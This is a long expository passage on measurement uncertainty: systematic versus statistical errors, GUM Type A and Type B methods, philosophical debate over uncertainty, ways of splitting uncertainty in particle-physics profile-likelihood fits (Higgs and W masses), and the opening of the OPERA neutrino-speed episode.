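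A randomatic experimenter might assume instead that each constant error is equally likely to lie anywhere between its limits. That gives standard deviations of 2.3 and 3.5 Bq, and all the components together give 9.87 Bq. Multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives ± 19.3 Bq. If the laboratory repeated both the calibration and the count while the two constant errors stayed the same, these ranges would contain the true activity in the following proportion of cases:

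| Constant errors | Orthodox, ± 27.5 Bq | Randomatic, ± 19.3 Bq |
|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 99.8% | 97% |
| Both at their upper limits | 97.5% | 85% |

The orthodox range contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever the constant errors are, but it is usually wider than necessary. The randomatic range contains the true value about 95% of the time when averaged over all possible values of the constant errors, but not for every value. Because the orthodox theory assigns no probabilities to constant errors, an experimenter using it to compare results can say only whether two ranges overlap, not how improbable a disagreement is.

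### Three arguments for treating every error as random

Colclough considered three possible justifications for the randomatic theory and rejected them all. One appears to prove, from the undisputed law of error propagation, that systematic errors combine in quadrature. Under this law, when errors are small, the error in a result is the sum of the errors in its inputs, each multiplied by the sensitivity of the result to that input. Suppose a laboratory corrects for an offset and a scale error, leaving errors of 3 Bq and 4 Bq. The square of their sum is 3² + 4² + 2 × 3 × 4. If the last term averages to zero, 25 remains, and the combined error is typically 5 Bq.

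The proof assumes its conclusion, because the last term averages to zero only if the errors vary independently between repetitions and at least one of them averages to zero. If both corrections come from simplified theories that every laboratory uses, the 3 and the 4 are constants, so the last term is always 24 and the error is always 7 Bq. Experimenters also leave some small effects uncorrected because they can't estimate a reliable correction, and there is no reason to expect these effects to average to zero.

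A second justification is that every systematic error belongs to a physical population, as a barometer's zero error does. He accepted many of these populations but denied that their averages are generally zero. Some errors can have only one sign, such as the extra apparent width of a tilted target. A defender could suppose that the averages come from a wider population that includes positive and negative values, but then each repetition would have to begin by drawing a new average, perhaps by choosing a new barometer design, and the laboratory wants to know the uncertainty of a different experiment.

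de Courtenay and Grégis (2017), in *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, describe a later version of this argument by Willink. A laboratory that needs a calibrated gauge can often choose between many suppliers who use different methods and apparatus. The error in the gauge it buys is then like one draw from the population of suppliers' errors, so it has a frequency distribution even though it never changes in the buyer's own laboratory. This requires enough suppliers and real differences between them. Willink also assumes that somebody can propose an adequate distribution for their errors. If all the suppliers rely on the same faulty standard, the population shares a bias that its spread does not reveal.

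The remaining justification treats probability as a degree of belief. If an experimenter knows only that an error lies between −*a* and +*a*, a uniform distribution between those limits, with a mean of zero, seems to express that knowledge. Colclough objected that different people will choose different distributions and so report different uncertainties. Bayesians usually answer that data bring people with different starting beliefs closer together. Colclough replied that nobody collects such data on a systematic error, so the initial guess is never corrected.

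This reply is partly a matter of definition, because he held that an average error stops being systematic once somebody has measured it. It applies to unmeasured errors, such as a wrong certificate, but not to the detector's efficiency, for which the calibration had almost entirely replaced the initial belief. But orthodox experimenters also need judgement to deal with unmeasured errors. They rarely know the largest possible error, so they use "credible bounds" (Eisenhart's term), which Colclough conceded are often arbitrary in difficult cases. A distribution requires more judgement than a pair of limits, because its author must also decide where the centre lies and whether the errors are independent of each other.

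### Type A and Type B

Metrologists adopted quadrature for all components while the argument continued. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in the field, asked its bureau to resolve the disagreement about how to express uncertainty. In 1980 a working group recommended that laboratories list every component of the uncertainty and sort them into those evaluated by statistical methods (category A) and by other means (category B). For category B, laboratories should provide approximate variances, "the existence of which is assumed", and then combine all the variances in the usual way. The group also advised against the term "systematic uncertainty", which it considered misleading.

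In 1993, seven international organisations turned these recommendations into the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, and the two categories became Type A and Type B. Bokulich and Parker call this an "operationalist turn", because the type depends on how the laboratory evaluates a component, not on how the error behaves. The 8 Bq and the 4 Bq are both Type B because they come from the square-root rule. If the laboratory calibrated the detector twenty times and used the scatter of the results, the efficiency component would become Type A, but the error in the average of those calibrations would still be constant in all later counts.

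A typical Type B evaluation starts from a certificate. In an example from de Courtenay and Grégis, a laboratory measures the length of a metal gauge by comparing it with a standard gauge. The standard's certificate gives only a value for its length and the maximum error, *h*. With no reason to prefer any value within that range, the experimenter assigns a uniform distribution over it. This distribution has variance *h*²/3, so its standard deviation is *h*/√3. If *h* is 60 nanometres, the standard contributes an uncertainty of 34.6 nanometres. If the scatter of repeated comparisons contributes 30 nanometres, the combined standard uncertainty is √(30² + 34.6²), or 45.8 nanometres.

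Under this method, a distribution doesn't have to describe frequencies. The standard gauge has one length, and the uniform distribution describes what the experimenter knows about it. Assigning this distribution requires an assumption that the certificate doesn't supply, because a true length at the edge of the range is compatible with the certificate.

de Courtenay and Grégis trace the change to a weakness in frequentist statistics, which assigns probabilities only to outcomes that repetition could produce. A certificate's limits are not such a probability, and frequentism has no rule for combining them with a standard deviation. Laboratories therefore published two separate statements, one about scatter and one about limits. Users in science, industry and government wanted a single figure. One figure is also easier to pass on, since a laboratory can enter the combined uncertainty of one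 measurement as a component of the next.

Statisticians complained that the new figure mixed two kinds of probability. One of them, Leon Gleser, thought neither frequentists nor Bayesians could fully endorse it. Other specialists proposed using degrees of belief for every component, including the random ones, and a supplement to the GUM developed this approach in 2008.

The Bayesian approach can change the reported uncertainty even when there is no systematic error. The readings 394, 398, 400, 402 and 406 Bq have an average of 400 Bq, and the GUM's 1993 method gives this average a standard uncertainty of 2 Bq. With the usual prior for an unknown mean and scatter, the Bayesian standard deviation is larger by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3)), where *n* is the number of readings. For five readings that gives 2.83 Bq, and for three readings the standard deviation is infinite. The 95% intervals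 are the same in both approaches, about 394.4 to 405.6 Bq, because frequentists also widen their intervals when there are few readings.

### The sum of three unknown offsets

The difference between adding limits and adding variances is clearest when none of the errors is random. Suppose an instrument's reading includes the sum of three constant offsets, each somewhere between −1 and +1 in some unit. The sum must lie between −3 and +3, so the orthodox limit is 3.

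For the GUM's figure, let each offset have a uniform distribution, with a variance of 1/3. If the offsets are independent, their variances add up to 1, so two standard deviations of the sum equal 2. The three offsets are then the coordinates of a point that is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 2 and a volume of 8. The points with sums above +2 fill a small pyramid, with a volume of 1/6, at the corner where all three offsets are near +1. Those with sums below −2 fill an equal pyramid at the opposite corner. Together the pyramids occupy 1/24 of the cube, so the sum falls outside ±2 about 4.2% of the time.

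If a factory made 1,000 such instruments, about 42 would have a total offset beyond ± 2. If one of these has offsets of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its readings are always 2.4 too high, and a range of ± 2 around them never includes the true value. The 4.2% is therefore the proportion of instruments that miss the true value, not how often any single instrument misses it.

The figure of 3 is the furthest off this particular instrument could be. The figure of 2 is the limit within which the total offsets of about 95% of such instruments lie. Someone who knows only the limits, and judges the uniform distributions and independence reasonable, should also be about 96% confident that this instrument's total offset is within ±2. A buyer who will combine readings from hundreds of these instruments can use the figure of 2. If a single instrument must never be wrong by more than 2.5, its buyer needs the limit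 of 3 and should reject or calibrate the instrument.

As the number of offsets grows, the limit becomes less and less informative:

| Number of offsets | Sum of the limits | Two standard deviations | Instruments beyond two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.2% |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 4.5% |

With a single offset, two standard deviations give a range wider than the known limits, so quadrature is the more pessimistic method. With twelve offsets, the limit is 12, three times the quadrature figure. If the assumptions hold, only about one instrument in 59,000 would have a total offset beyond 8, so using 12 guards against a case that almost never occurs.

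The quadrature figure changes when the assumptions fail. If the three offsets must lie between 0 and 1, the total exceeds 2 in one instrument out of six. If they have a common cause and are always equal, it exceeds 2 in one out of three. The GUM covers both cases with instructions to correct known biases and include correlations, but a laboratory can follow them only if it knows about the biases and correlations. The limit of 3 holds in every case.

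### The dispute over the definition

The 1993 GUM distinguishes two senses of "uncertainty", doubt about a result and a number that expresses that doubt. It formally defines uncertainty in the second sense, as a parameter, such as a standard deviation, that describes the spread of the values one could reasonably attribute to the measurand. In 2023 the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which now maintains the guide, published a new introduction, GUM-1. It uses the first sense, the remaining doubt about the true value, and treats standard deviations, intervals and probability distributions as ways to express that doubt.

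Possolo (2021), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had used similar wording two years earlier in a referee's report on an article about error and uncertainty. He agreed with its conclusion that the two concepts are not fundamentally different and offer complementary interpretations of the remaining doubt.

Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object to the 2023 definition and to a proposal to put it in the next edition of the official vocabulary. They belong to the committee's working group on vocabulary but wrote in their own names. They first object that doubt is a psychological state, whereas laboratories need something to calculate with, and ask whether a metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts. A defender of the definition could answer that the budget would still list standard deviations, as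 expressions of the doubt. Mari and colleagues anticipate this reply and see no evidence that distinguishing the doubt from its expression is an improvement.

Their next objection concerns the true value, which the 1993 guide deliberately avoided because nobody can know it. Under the older definition, physicists who believe in true values and those who don't can both use the guide. They also point out that many measurands have no single true value. For example, if a table's edges are not quite parallel, "the width of the table" covers a small range of values. The guide calls the resulting uncertainty intrinsic, and the vocabulary calls it definitional. The phrase "the true value" in the 2023 wording seems to exclude such cases.

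Mari and colleagues accept that "parameter" has become too narrow, since some measurements need a whole distribution or several quantities at once. They propose calling uncertainty a "mathematical entity", a broader term that includes parameters.

The choice of definition does not affect whether a constant error can have a distribution. Mari and colleagues see nothing controversial in basing a Type B evaluation on degrees of belief. They argue only that the way one evaluates an uncertainty should not determine what the uncertainty is. Under either definition, the laboratory may give the efficiency a standard deviation of 2% and report 8.94 Bq.

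### Belief, performance and robustness

de Courtenay and Grégis accept that frequentism could not handle systematic errors but regret part of what replaced it. If a laboratory reports a 95% degree of belief, they argue, other people can accept it only as testimony. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure with a known success rate, so its users have a reason to trust it that does not depend on the laboratory's opinion. This contrast is too sharp for a single result, since nobody can tell from one interval of either kind whether it contains the true value. Users can also test stated beliefs in bulk, by counting how often a laboratory's intervals contain the values that better measurements later establish.

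They have a stronger argument for keeping the concept of error. A laboratory corrects its readings because it is aiming at a true value, even though it can never compare its result with that value directly. When several laboratories measure the same quantity by different methods and disagree, they look for constant errors, which reflection on one laboratory's beliefs would not have revealed. For example, when physicists began using the Josephson effect, which occurs in superconductors, to measure certain fundamental constants, the new measurements exposed significant biases in the older values.

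The philosopher Kent Staley interprets systematic uncertainty without using a distribution. His *Securing the Empirical Value of Measurement Results* (2016) describes its estimation in particle physics as a minimal form of robustness analysis, which tests whether a conclusion survives changes in the assumptions behind it. *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism* (Ritson and Staley, 2020) divides the process into stages. The detector can illustrate these stages. The laboratory first calculates 400 Bq from its count and an efficiency of 0.25. It then uses the Poisson law to obtain 400 ± 4 Bq, a result that is useful only if the efficiency is right. Finally, it repeats the calculation with other plausible efficiencies. An efficiency of 0.245 gives 408 Bq and 0.255 gives 392 Bq, so the laboratory adds a systematic uncertainty of 8 Bq. If a critic suggests that the efficiency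 may be 0.255, the laboratory can reply that its stated range already allows for this.

On this account, the 8 Bq measures how far the result moves when an assumption changes. It assigns no probability to a constant, so the objection to distributions doesn't arise. But it also gives no reason to add the 8 Bq to the 4 Bq in quadrature, because a shift between two calculations is not a variance until someone decides how probable the alternatives are. Ritson and Staley write the two uncertainties side by side.

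They use the account to answer a worry about circular reasoning. The ATLAS experiment measured the ratio of positively to negatively charged W bosons produced in proton collisions as 1.295, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.003 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.010. The ratio helps physicists choose between competing descriptions of how a proton's constituents share its momentum. However, ATLAS had already assumed one such description in its simulations, and the ratio favoured a close relative of it over a rival. The reasoning would be circular if the assumption had produced the result. ATLAS found that the choice of description added only about 0.1% uncertainty to the factors that correct the counts of W bosons, compared with about 1.9% from all sources. If the choice had mattered much more, the uncertainty would have been too large for the ratio to favour either description.

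The method protects only against flaws in the assumptions that somebody thought of varying. Ritson and Staley concede that no procedure can identify every doubtful assumption, and they describe the process as managing risk. A Bayesian calculation has the same limitation, because it can average only over the unknowns in its model.

In the conference abstract *An Epistemological Function for Systematic Uncertainty in Data to Phenomenon Inferences*, Staley makes a more contentious argument. If the purpose of systematic uncertainty is to manage a result's dependence on theory, he argues, physicists should not calculate it with Bayesian methods or any others that remove the distinction between systematic and statistical uncertainty. The premise supports the weaker conclusion that laboratories should not publish only the total, since only then does the reader lose the information. A laboratory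 that averages over the efficiency can still publish the shift that each assumption causes, and the 1980 recommendations asked for a complete list of components.

In *How uncertainty and underdetermination allow measurement to produce useful results*, Beauchemin and Staley consider someone measuring an object's diameter with a caliper. The person measuring can allow for the temperatures of the object and the scale, the roughness of the contact and the play between the caliper's legs, but each allowance takes time and further measurements. The purpose of the measurement and the equipment don't determine which allowances to make, and different choices may give different diameters. A stated uncertainty lets people who didn't make these choices see how much the choices affect the result.

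Such an assessment need not produce a number. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, compare three historical measurements of the speed of light. In 1728 James Bradley calculated it from small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars. He estimated that the positions were uncertain by 2 seconds of arc, but did not convert this into an uncertainty in the speed. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau sent light through the gaps in a spinning toothed wheel to a distant mirror and watched whether the returning light passed through a gap or struck a tooth. He averaged 28 measurements and published no uncertainty, but he varied the speed of the wheel, the optical aperture and other conditions to check that his results agreed.

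Alfred Cornu repeated Fizeau's experiment in the 1870s and reported 300,400 ± 300 kilometres per second. He devoted about 75 pages to errors of the method alone. The ±300 was the 0.1% precision he had aimed for, and he argued that each source of error was small enough to be compatible with it. Beauchemin and Staley conclude that all three men did the same essential work, investigating what could change the result and submitting it to the judgement of others.

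The outcomes show why a stated uncertainty is still useful. The speed of light is 299,792.458 kilometres per second, so Cornu's result was 608 kilometres per second too high, about twice his stated uncertainty. Showing that each error is below some limit does not keep their sum below it, since three errors just under 0.1% could add up to nearly 0.3%. Fizeau's value was roughly 5% too high, and a reader could not have worked out from his precautions how large an error to expect.

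Beauchemin and Staley agree that numerical uncertainties allow finer judgements. In 1972 a team measured the speed of light as 299,792,457.4 ± 1.1 metres per second, and other laboratories obtained compatible results. In 1983 metrologists fixed the value at exactly 299,792,458 and used it to define the metre. They needed numerical uncertainties to know how much error this decision would pass on to every measurement of length.

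## Splitting a total uncertainty into statistical and systematic parts

Physicists usually report the statistical and systematic uncertainties separately, as in 400 ± 4 (statistical) ± 8 (systematic) Bq. One practical reason, as Barlow argued, is that this lets others combine results that share a systematic error.

The other reason to split the total is to plan further measurements. Counting for four times as long lowers the laboratory's total only to 8.25 Bq. If 8 Bq came from counting and 4 Bq from the calibration, the same extra counting would lower the total to 5.7 Bq.

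The split between statistical and systematic uncertainty is obvious for a measurement with one detector and one calibration. Large experiments fit thousands of unknowns at once, and the usual way of splitting their total uncertainty can give misleading figures for both parts.

### One likelihood for both counts

A likelihood gives the probability of the recorded data for each possible value of the unknown parameters. The laboratory has two unknowns, the activity *A* and the efficiency ε. The efficiency is a nuisance parameter, because the laboratory needs it but has no interest in it for its own sake. The data are the two counts, and their probabilities multiply:

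L(*A*, ε) = P(10,000 | 100ε*A*) × P(2,500 | 10,000ε)

Here P(*n* | μ) is the Poisson probability of *n* counts when the average is μ. The first factor alone cannot separate the efficiency from the activity. The second factor describes the calibration, which physicists call an auxiliary measurement. An activity of 400 Bq with an efficiency of 0.25 gives the highest likelihood. An activity of 392.2 Bq with an efficiency of 0.255 gives the same first factor, but the second factor is 39% lower because the average calibration count would then be 2,550.

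To obtain a statement about the activity alone, physicists usually profile the likelihood. For each possible activity, they choose the efficiency that fits both counts best:

L_prof(*A*) = L(*A*, ε̂(*A*)), where ε̂(*A*) = 12,500 / (100*A* + 10,000)

For an assumed activity, the best-fit efficiency is the total number of counts divided by the total number of decays in the two sources. It is 0.25 for an activity of 400 Bq and 0.2451 for 410 Bq. At 410 Bq, the fit predicts 10,049 sample counts and 2,451 calibration counts. Each differs from the observed count by about 49, which is half a standard deviation for the sample and one standard deviation for the calibration.

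Substituting the best efficiency leaves a function of the activity alone:

ln L_prof(*A*) = 10,000 ln *A* − 12,500 ln(*A* + 100) + constant

The logarithm peaks at 400 Bq, and its curvature there gives the uncertainty. The second derivative is −10,000/400² + 12,500/500² = −0.0625 + 0.05 = −1/80, so the variance is 80 and the standard deviation is 8.94 Bq. If the laboratory knew the efficiency exactly, only the −0.0625 term would remain, and the standard deviation would be 4 Bq. The usual 68% interval, where the logarithm is within 0.5 of its peak value, runs from 391.2 to 409.1 Bq. It is slightly lopsided for the same reason that Monte Carlo propagation gave a lopsided interval when the calibration was poor.

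A frequentist can obtain this result without giving the efficiency a probability distribution, by treating the calibration as data and imagining it repeated along with the count, as in Colclough's account. A Bayesian who averages over the efficiency gets almost the same figure.

This argument is weaker for some of the nuisance parameters in large experiments. *Combination of Higgs boson measurements at √s = 13 TeV* (2026), by the ATLAS Collaboration, describes a likelihood with about 6,300 of them. Most have a normal curve in place of the second Poisson factor, and the collaboration treats each curve as representing an auxiliary measurement. Physicists did make such measurements for the detector's energy scale. But other parameters describe terms that theorists have not yet calculated in their predictions. Nobody has measured those terms, so the width of the curve is a judgement and the repeated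 measurement is hypothetical.

### Why physicists fit everything together

An older method keeps the calibration out of the fit. The analyst fits the main data with the nuisance parameter fixed, then varies the parameter and adds the resulting change in quadrature to the statistical uncertainty, as Ritson and Staley describe. For the detector, this agrees with the result from the likelihood.

The two methods differ when the main data also contain information about the nuisance parameter. *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination* (van Dyk and Lyons, 2023) uses the example of a particle's straight track through a detector. Three planes, at distances of 3, 4 and 5 units, each record the particle's height with an uncertainty of 1. The physicist wants the slope, and the height at distance zero is a nuisance parameter. A fourth plane at zero supplies the auxiliary measurement.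 Suppose its uncertainty is 4. By the paper's formulas, the older method gives a slope uncertainty of 0.97 and the joint fit gives 0.58. The first three planes alone would give 0.71, so adding the fourth plane makes the slope less certain under the older method.

They generally recommend the joint fit but see a use for the older one. A joint fit lets the main data revise the calibration, which does harm if the model of the main data is wrong. An analyst who distrusts part of the model may prefer the older fit, despite its larger uncertainty.

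### The frozen fit

A joint fit gives only the total uncertainty, so physicists need another step to divide it. *A detailed map of Higgs boson interactions by the ATLAS experiment* (2022) describes the common method. Physicists hold the nuisance parameters that have auxiliary constraints fixed at their best-fit values, repeat the fit, and call the remaining uncertainty statistical. The systematic uncertainty is the square root of the total squared minus the statistical squared. To find the contribution of one group of parameters, they fix only that group and do the same subtraction.

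For the detector, freezing the efficiency at 0.25 leaves 4 Bq, and √(80 − 16) is 8 Bq, as expected. Physicists call the 8 Bq the impact of the efficiency. They also use the word for a slightly different calculation, defined in *The CMS statistical analysis and combination tool* (2024), which describes software from CMS, another experiment at CERN. The analyst shifts one fitted nuisance parameter by its uncertainty, refits everything else, and records how far the result moves. For the detector, this also gives about 8 Bq.

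The recipe always works with one count and one calibration. The sample count gives no information about the efficiency unless the laboratory already knows the activity, so freezing the efficiency only removes the calibration's contribution. When two measurements of the same quantity are combined, freezing a parameter also changes the weight each one gets.

### The Higgs boson's mass from two channels

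Pinto, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty components in profile likelihood fits*, show the problem with an ATLAS measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle that ATLAS and CMS discovered in 2012. The experiment measured the mass from two kinds of decay, or channels. Decays into two photons are plentiful, but the calibration of photon energies limits their precision. Decays into four leptons (electrons or muons) are rare, but ATLAS measures their energies very well. In GeV, a unit of a thousand MeV, the results were:

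| Channel | Mass | Statistical | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photons | 124.93 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Four leptons | 124.79 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The best average weights each channel in proportion to one over its total variance. The photon channel has a variance of 0.21² + 0.34², or 0.160, and the lepton channel has 0.36² + 0.09², or 0.138. The weights are therefore 0.46 for photons and 0.54 for leptons, and the combined uncertainty is 0.27 GeV. A likelihood with one nuisance parameter for each calibration gives the same average and total uncertainty.

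Because the average is a weighted sum, each channel's uncertainties enter it multiplied by the channel's weight. The statistical part is

√((0.46 × 0.21)² + (0.54 × 0.36)²) = 0.22 GeV

and the systematic part, from 0.34 and 0.09 in the same way, is 0.16 GeV. In quadrature they give 0.27.

Freezing the nuisance parameters produces a different split. With both calibrations fixed, the fit no longer down-weights the photon channel, and the weights depend only on the statistical uncertainties, becoming 0.75 for photons and 0.25 for leptons. The frozen fit gives a statistical uncertainty of 0.18 GeV. Subtracting this in quadrature from the total, which is still 0.27 GeV, leaves an impact of 0.20 GeV, so the systematic part is now the larger one.

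The 0.18 GeV is correct for a different average, the one ATLAS would have used if it had known both calibrations perfectly. If ATLAS could collect many new sets of collisions of the same size and analyse each with the same calibrations and weights, the results would scatter by 0.22 GeV, which is what Pinto and colleagues mean by a statistical uncertainty. The original paper, *Measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the H→ZZ\*→4ℓ and H→γγ channels* (2018), describes the frozen figure as a lower bound on the statistical uncertainty and mentions the weighted average as an alternative.

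The size of the gap depends on how much the channels differ. Pinto and colleagues repeated the comparison with CMS data, where the statistical and systematic uncertainties were 0.18 and 0.19 GeV in the photon channel and 0.19 and 0.09 GeV in the lepton channel. The frozen fit gives about 0.13 and 0.10 GeV for the combination, close to the 0.14 and 0.09 GeV from the other method. They also constructed an extreme case where one channel has a statistical uncertainty of 0.1 GeV and a systematic uncertainty of 0.5 GeV, and the other has the reverse. The channels have equal weights, so each part of the combined uncertainty is 0.25 GeV, but the frozen fit gives 0.10 GeV for the statistical part and 0.35 GeV for the systematic part.

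### What more data would do

With unlimited data, the lepton channel alone would measure the Higgs mass to 0.09 GeV, and adding the photon channel would improve on that very slightly. Someone planning a longer run would wrongly get a limit of 0.20 GeV from the impact split if they assumed that the systematic part stays the same while the statistical part shrinks with the square root of the data.

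The same formula gives the intermediate case. If the two calibrations do not improve, the combined uncertainty in GeV would be:

| Amount of data | Actual uncertainty | Prediction from the impact split | Prediction from the weighted split |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ten times as much | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Pinto and colleagues use the last row as evidence against impacts, but the weighted split also fails to predict the limit. Its 0.16 GeV assumes that ATLAS keeps today's weights, whereas the best weight for the lepton channel rises from 0.54 to 0.85 and then to 0.93 as the data grow. Even a well-calculated split of the combined uncertainty is therefore not enough to forecast the gain from a longer run. A planner needs the statistical and systematic uncertainties of each channel, or the whole likelihood.

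### Fluctuating each observation

Pinto and colleagues propose a split that works for any likelihood, including those with Poisson counts and asymmetric constraints. The best-fit result depends on all the observations, including the calibration results. The analyst raises each observation in turn by its standard deviation, holding the others at their measured values, then refits every parameter and records how far the result shifts. The squared shifts from the main data add up to the statistical variance, and those from the calibrations add up to the systematic variance.

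On the detector, raising the sample count from 10,000 to 10,100 moves the activity up by 4 Bq. Raising the calibration count from 2,500 to 2,550 moves it down by 7.8 Bq. For the Higgs mass there are four observations to raise:

| Observation raised by one standard deviation | Movement of the combined mass |
|---|---|
| Photon channel's mass | 0.097 GeV |
| Lepton channel's mass | 0.193 GeV |
| Photon calibration | 0.157 GeV |
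| Lepton calibration | 0.048 GeV |

Added in quadrature, the first two rows give 0.22, the last two give 0.16, and all four give 0.27. If a step of one standard deviation is too large for the result to change in proportion, the analyst can take smaller steps or draw the observations at random many times and measure the spread of the results.

Physicists most need the split when they average measurements, and the method passed a test of that use. Pinto and colleagues simulated W boson decays and extracted the boson's mass from the same events using each of two measured quantities. The two results share their calibration errors and some of their chance fluctuations. Averaging them with the new components gave an uncertainty of 49.6 MeV, the same as averaging with the complete list of fitted parameters and their correlations. Fitting both quantities in one likelihood gave 49.5 MeV. Pinto and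 colleagues conclude that physicists should not use impacts as inputs to such averages.

Their simulation also showed that the statistical part can shrink more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. With ten times as many events, the statistical uncertainty from the frozen fit to one of the quantities fell from 33.6 to 10.6 MeV, a factor of the square root of ten. With the new method, it fell only from 34.4 to 15.7 MeV. A larger sample constrains the nuisance parameters as well as the mass, so chance fluctuations in the sample also affect the mass through those parameters.

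### Two questions about the same efficiency

*The geometry of uncertainty decomposition in profile-likelihood fits* (Coelho Lopes de Sá, 2026) explains that the two methods disagree because shifting a fitted parameter measures something different from fluctuating the observation that constrains it. The paper derives this with differential geometry, but the detector example is enough to show it.

Suppose a second laboratory measures the same sample as 400 ± 8 Bq, with nearly all of the uncertainty coming from counting. The best average of the two results gives the first a weight of 0.44 and has an uncertainty of 5.96 Bq. The second result also helps determine the first detector's efficiency, because it provides an independent value of the activity to compare with the first laboratory's count. In the joint fit, the efficiency's uncertainty falls from 2% to 1.49%.

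To find the impact, an analyst shifts the efficiency by 1.49%, holds it there, and refits the activity, which moves by 4.77 Bq. To find the calibration's contribution, the analyst raises the calibration count by its 2% uncertainty and refits everything. The efficiency then moves by only 1.11%, because the second laboratory's result also constrains it, and the activity moves by 3.56 Bq.

| Method | Statistical part | Systematic part | Total |
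|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the efficiency | 3.58 Bq | 4.77 Bq | 5.96 Bq |
| Fluctuate each observation | 4.79 Bq | 3.56 Bq | 5.96 Bq |

The statistical part from each split nearly equals the systematic part from the other. Coelho Lopes de Sá shows that, for a single nuisance parameter, the ratio of the calibration's real contribution to the impact is the parameter's fitted uncertainty divided by its calibration uncertainty. Here that is 1.49/2, or 0.745. If the main data do not constrain the parameter, the ratio is one and the methods agree, as they did with a single count. The better the main data constrain the parameter, the more the impact exceeds the calibration's real contribution.

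The 3.56 Bq is how much the average would scatter if the first laboratory repeated its calibration many times and changed nothing else, so it is the figure to use when combining results that share that calibration. The 4.77 Bq is the drop in the total, in quadrature, if the efficiency were known exactly. The total would then be 3.58 Bq instead of 5.96 Bq, which is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for a much better calibration. Coelho Lopes de Sá recommends keeping impacts as a diagnostic, clearly labelled and separate from the list of sources.

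He also considers nuisance parameters that have no auxiliary measurement. For example, physicists often estimate a background from a signal-free control region and fit its size along with the other parameters. Freezing the background parameter shows how much the uncertainty would shrink if the background were known exactly, but the parameter has no calibration result to fluctuate. The control counts are part of the main data, so their fluctuations belong in the statistical part.

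### Current practice

Both methods are now in use. Walter, Bendavid and Long (2026), in *Efficient binned profile likelihood minimization for precision measurements with RABBIT*, describe fitting software that offers the two kinds of impact. They note that the components add in quadrature in the version based on fluctuating the calibration results, which helps when physicists combine independent measurements. In the 2026 Higgs combination, ATLAS used that version for one result, the total width of the Higgs boson, because it wanted a detailed breakdown. It considered the frozen fit sufficient for everything else, including the overall rate of Higgs events. That rate was 0.990 of the predicted rate, with a total uncertainty of about 0.05 and a statistical part of 0.027. A frozen fit can only understate the statistical part, so 0.027 is again a lower bound.

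The choice matters a great deal for the mass of the W boson. *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024) reports 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV from 117 million selected events, in a fit with about 4,000 nuisance parameters. CMS used the W data to constrain both the predicted motion of the W bosons and the momentum of the proton's constituents, rather than correcting the predicted motion with separate measurements of Z bosons. The headline split is 2.4 MeV statistical and 9.6 MeV systematic. CMS also published a breakdown based on fluctuating the observations, in which the data contribute 6.0 MeV and everything else about 7.9 MeV. The size of the data sample accounts for 6% of the variance in the first split and 37% in the second.

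## Errors nobody modelled: the historical record

Both ways of splitting the W boson's uncertainty divide only the errors that CMS included in its fit, and the fit doesn't show whether CMS left any out.

In the detector example, the efficiency error has a parameter in the likelihood, and the calibration count limits how large it can be. The second laboratory reported 432 ± 2.5 Bq for a sample of 400 Bq because its technician had misplaced the sample, and that error had no parameter. A complete formula for the average count would contain an extra factor *g* for the position:

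average count = time × efficiency × *g* × activity

The staff left *g* out of their calculation, which amounts to setting it to exactly 1 with a standard deviation of zero. Its true value was 1.08, but they could not have detected this from their counts, just as they could not have detected a wrong efficiency. The calculated uncertainty, about 0.6% of the result, would have been almost the same with the sample in the right place.

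Including a parameter helps only if its allowance is about the right size. If the staff had thought of the position and allowed 0.5% for it, their uncertainty would have risen from 2.5 to 3.3 Bq, and the error of 32 Bq would still have been almost ten times larger. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment had made an allowance for the component that failed, but it was too small.

### OPERA's early neutrinos

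OPERA was a detector in the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in central Italy. It recorded neutrinos that CERN sent through the Earth's crust from about 730 km away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. OPERA's main purpose was to detect one type of neutrino turning into another, but the collaboration also used it to measure the neutrinos' speed.

The neutrinos came from 10.5-microsecond pulses of protons that struck a graphite target. Nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino, so the physicists recorded the shape of every proton pulse, added the shapes together, and found the time shift that best matched the combined shape to the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. The clocks at the two ends used signals from the same GPS satellites. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm, which light covers in 0.67 nanoseconds (ns).

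In September 2011, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 ns earlier than light would have in a vacuum. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 ns and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4 ns. Combined in quadrature, these give 10.1 ns, so the result was 6.0 standard deviations from zero. The collaboration wrote that it could not explain the effect by any known systematic uncertainty.

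Physicists already had a reason to doubt the result, because neutrinos from an exploding star had reached the Earth in 1987 at a speed within two parts in a billion of the speed of light. If they had exceeded the speed of light by OPERA's margin of 25 parts in a million, they would have arrived about four years before the star's light. They had much lower energies than OPERA's neutrinos, however, so the two results did not strictly contradict each other.

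The 7.4 ns combined twelve components. The largest, 5.0 ns, was for the device that timed the protons at CERN. Another, 1.0 ns, was for the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the GPS time from the surface to OPERA's master clock underground. The team had measured the delay in this fibre as 40,996 ns by sending signals in both directions, and got the same figure by carrying an atomic clock from one end to the other.

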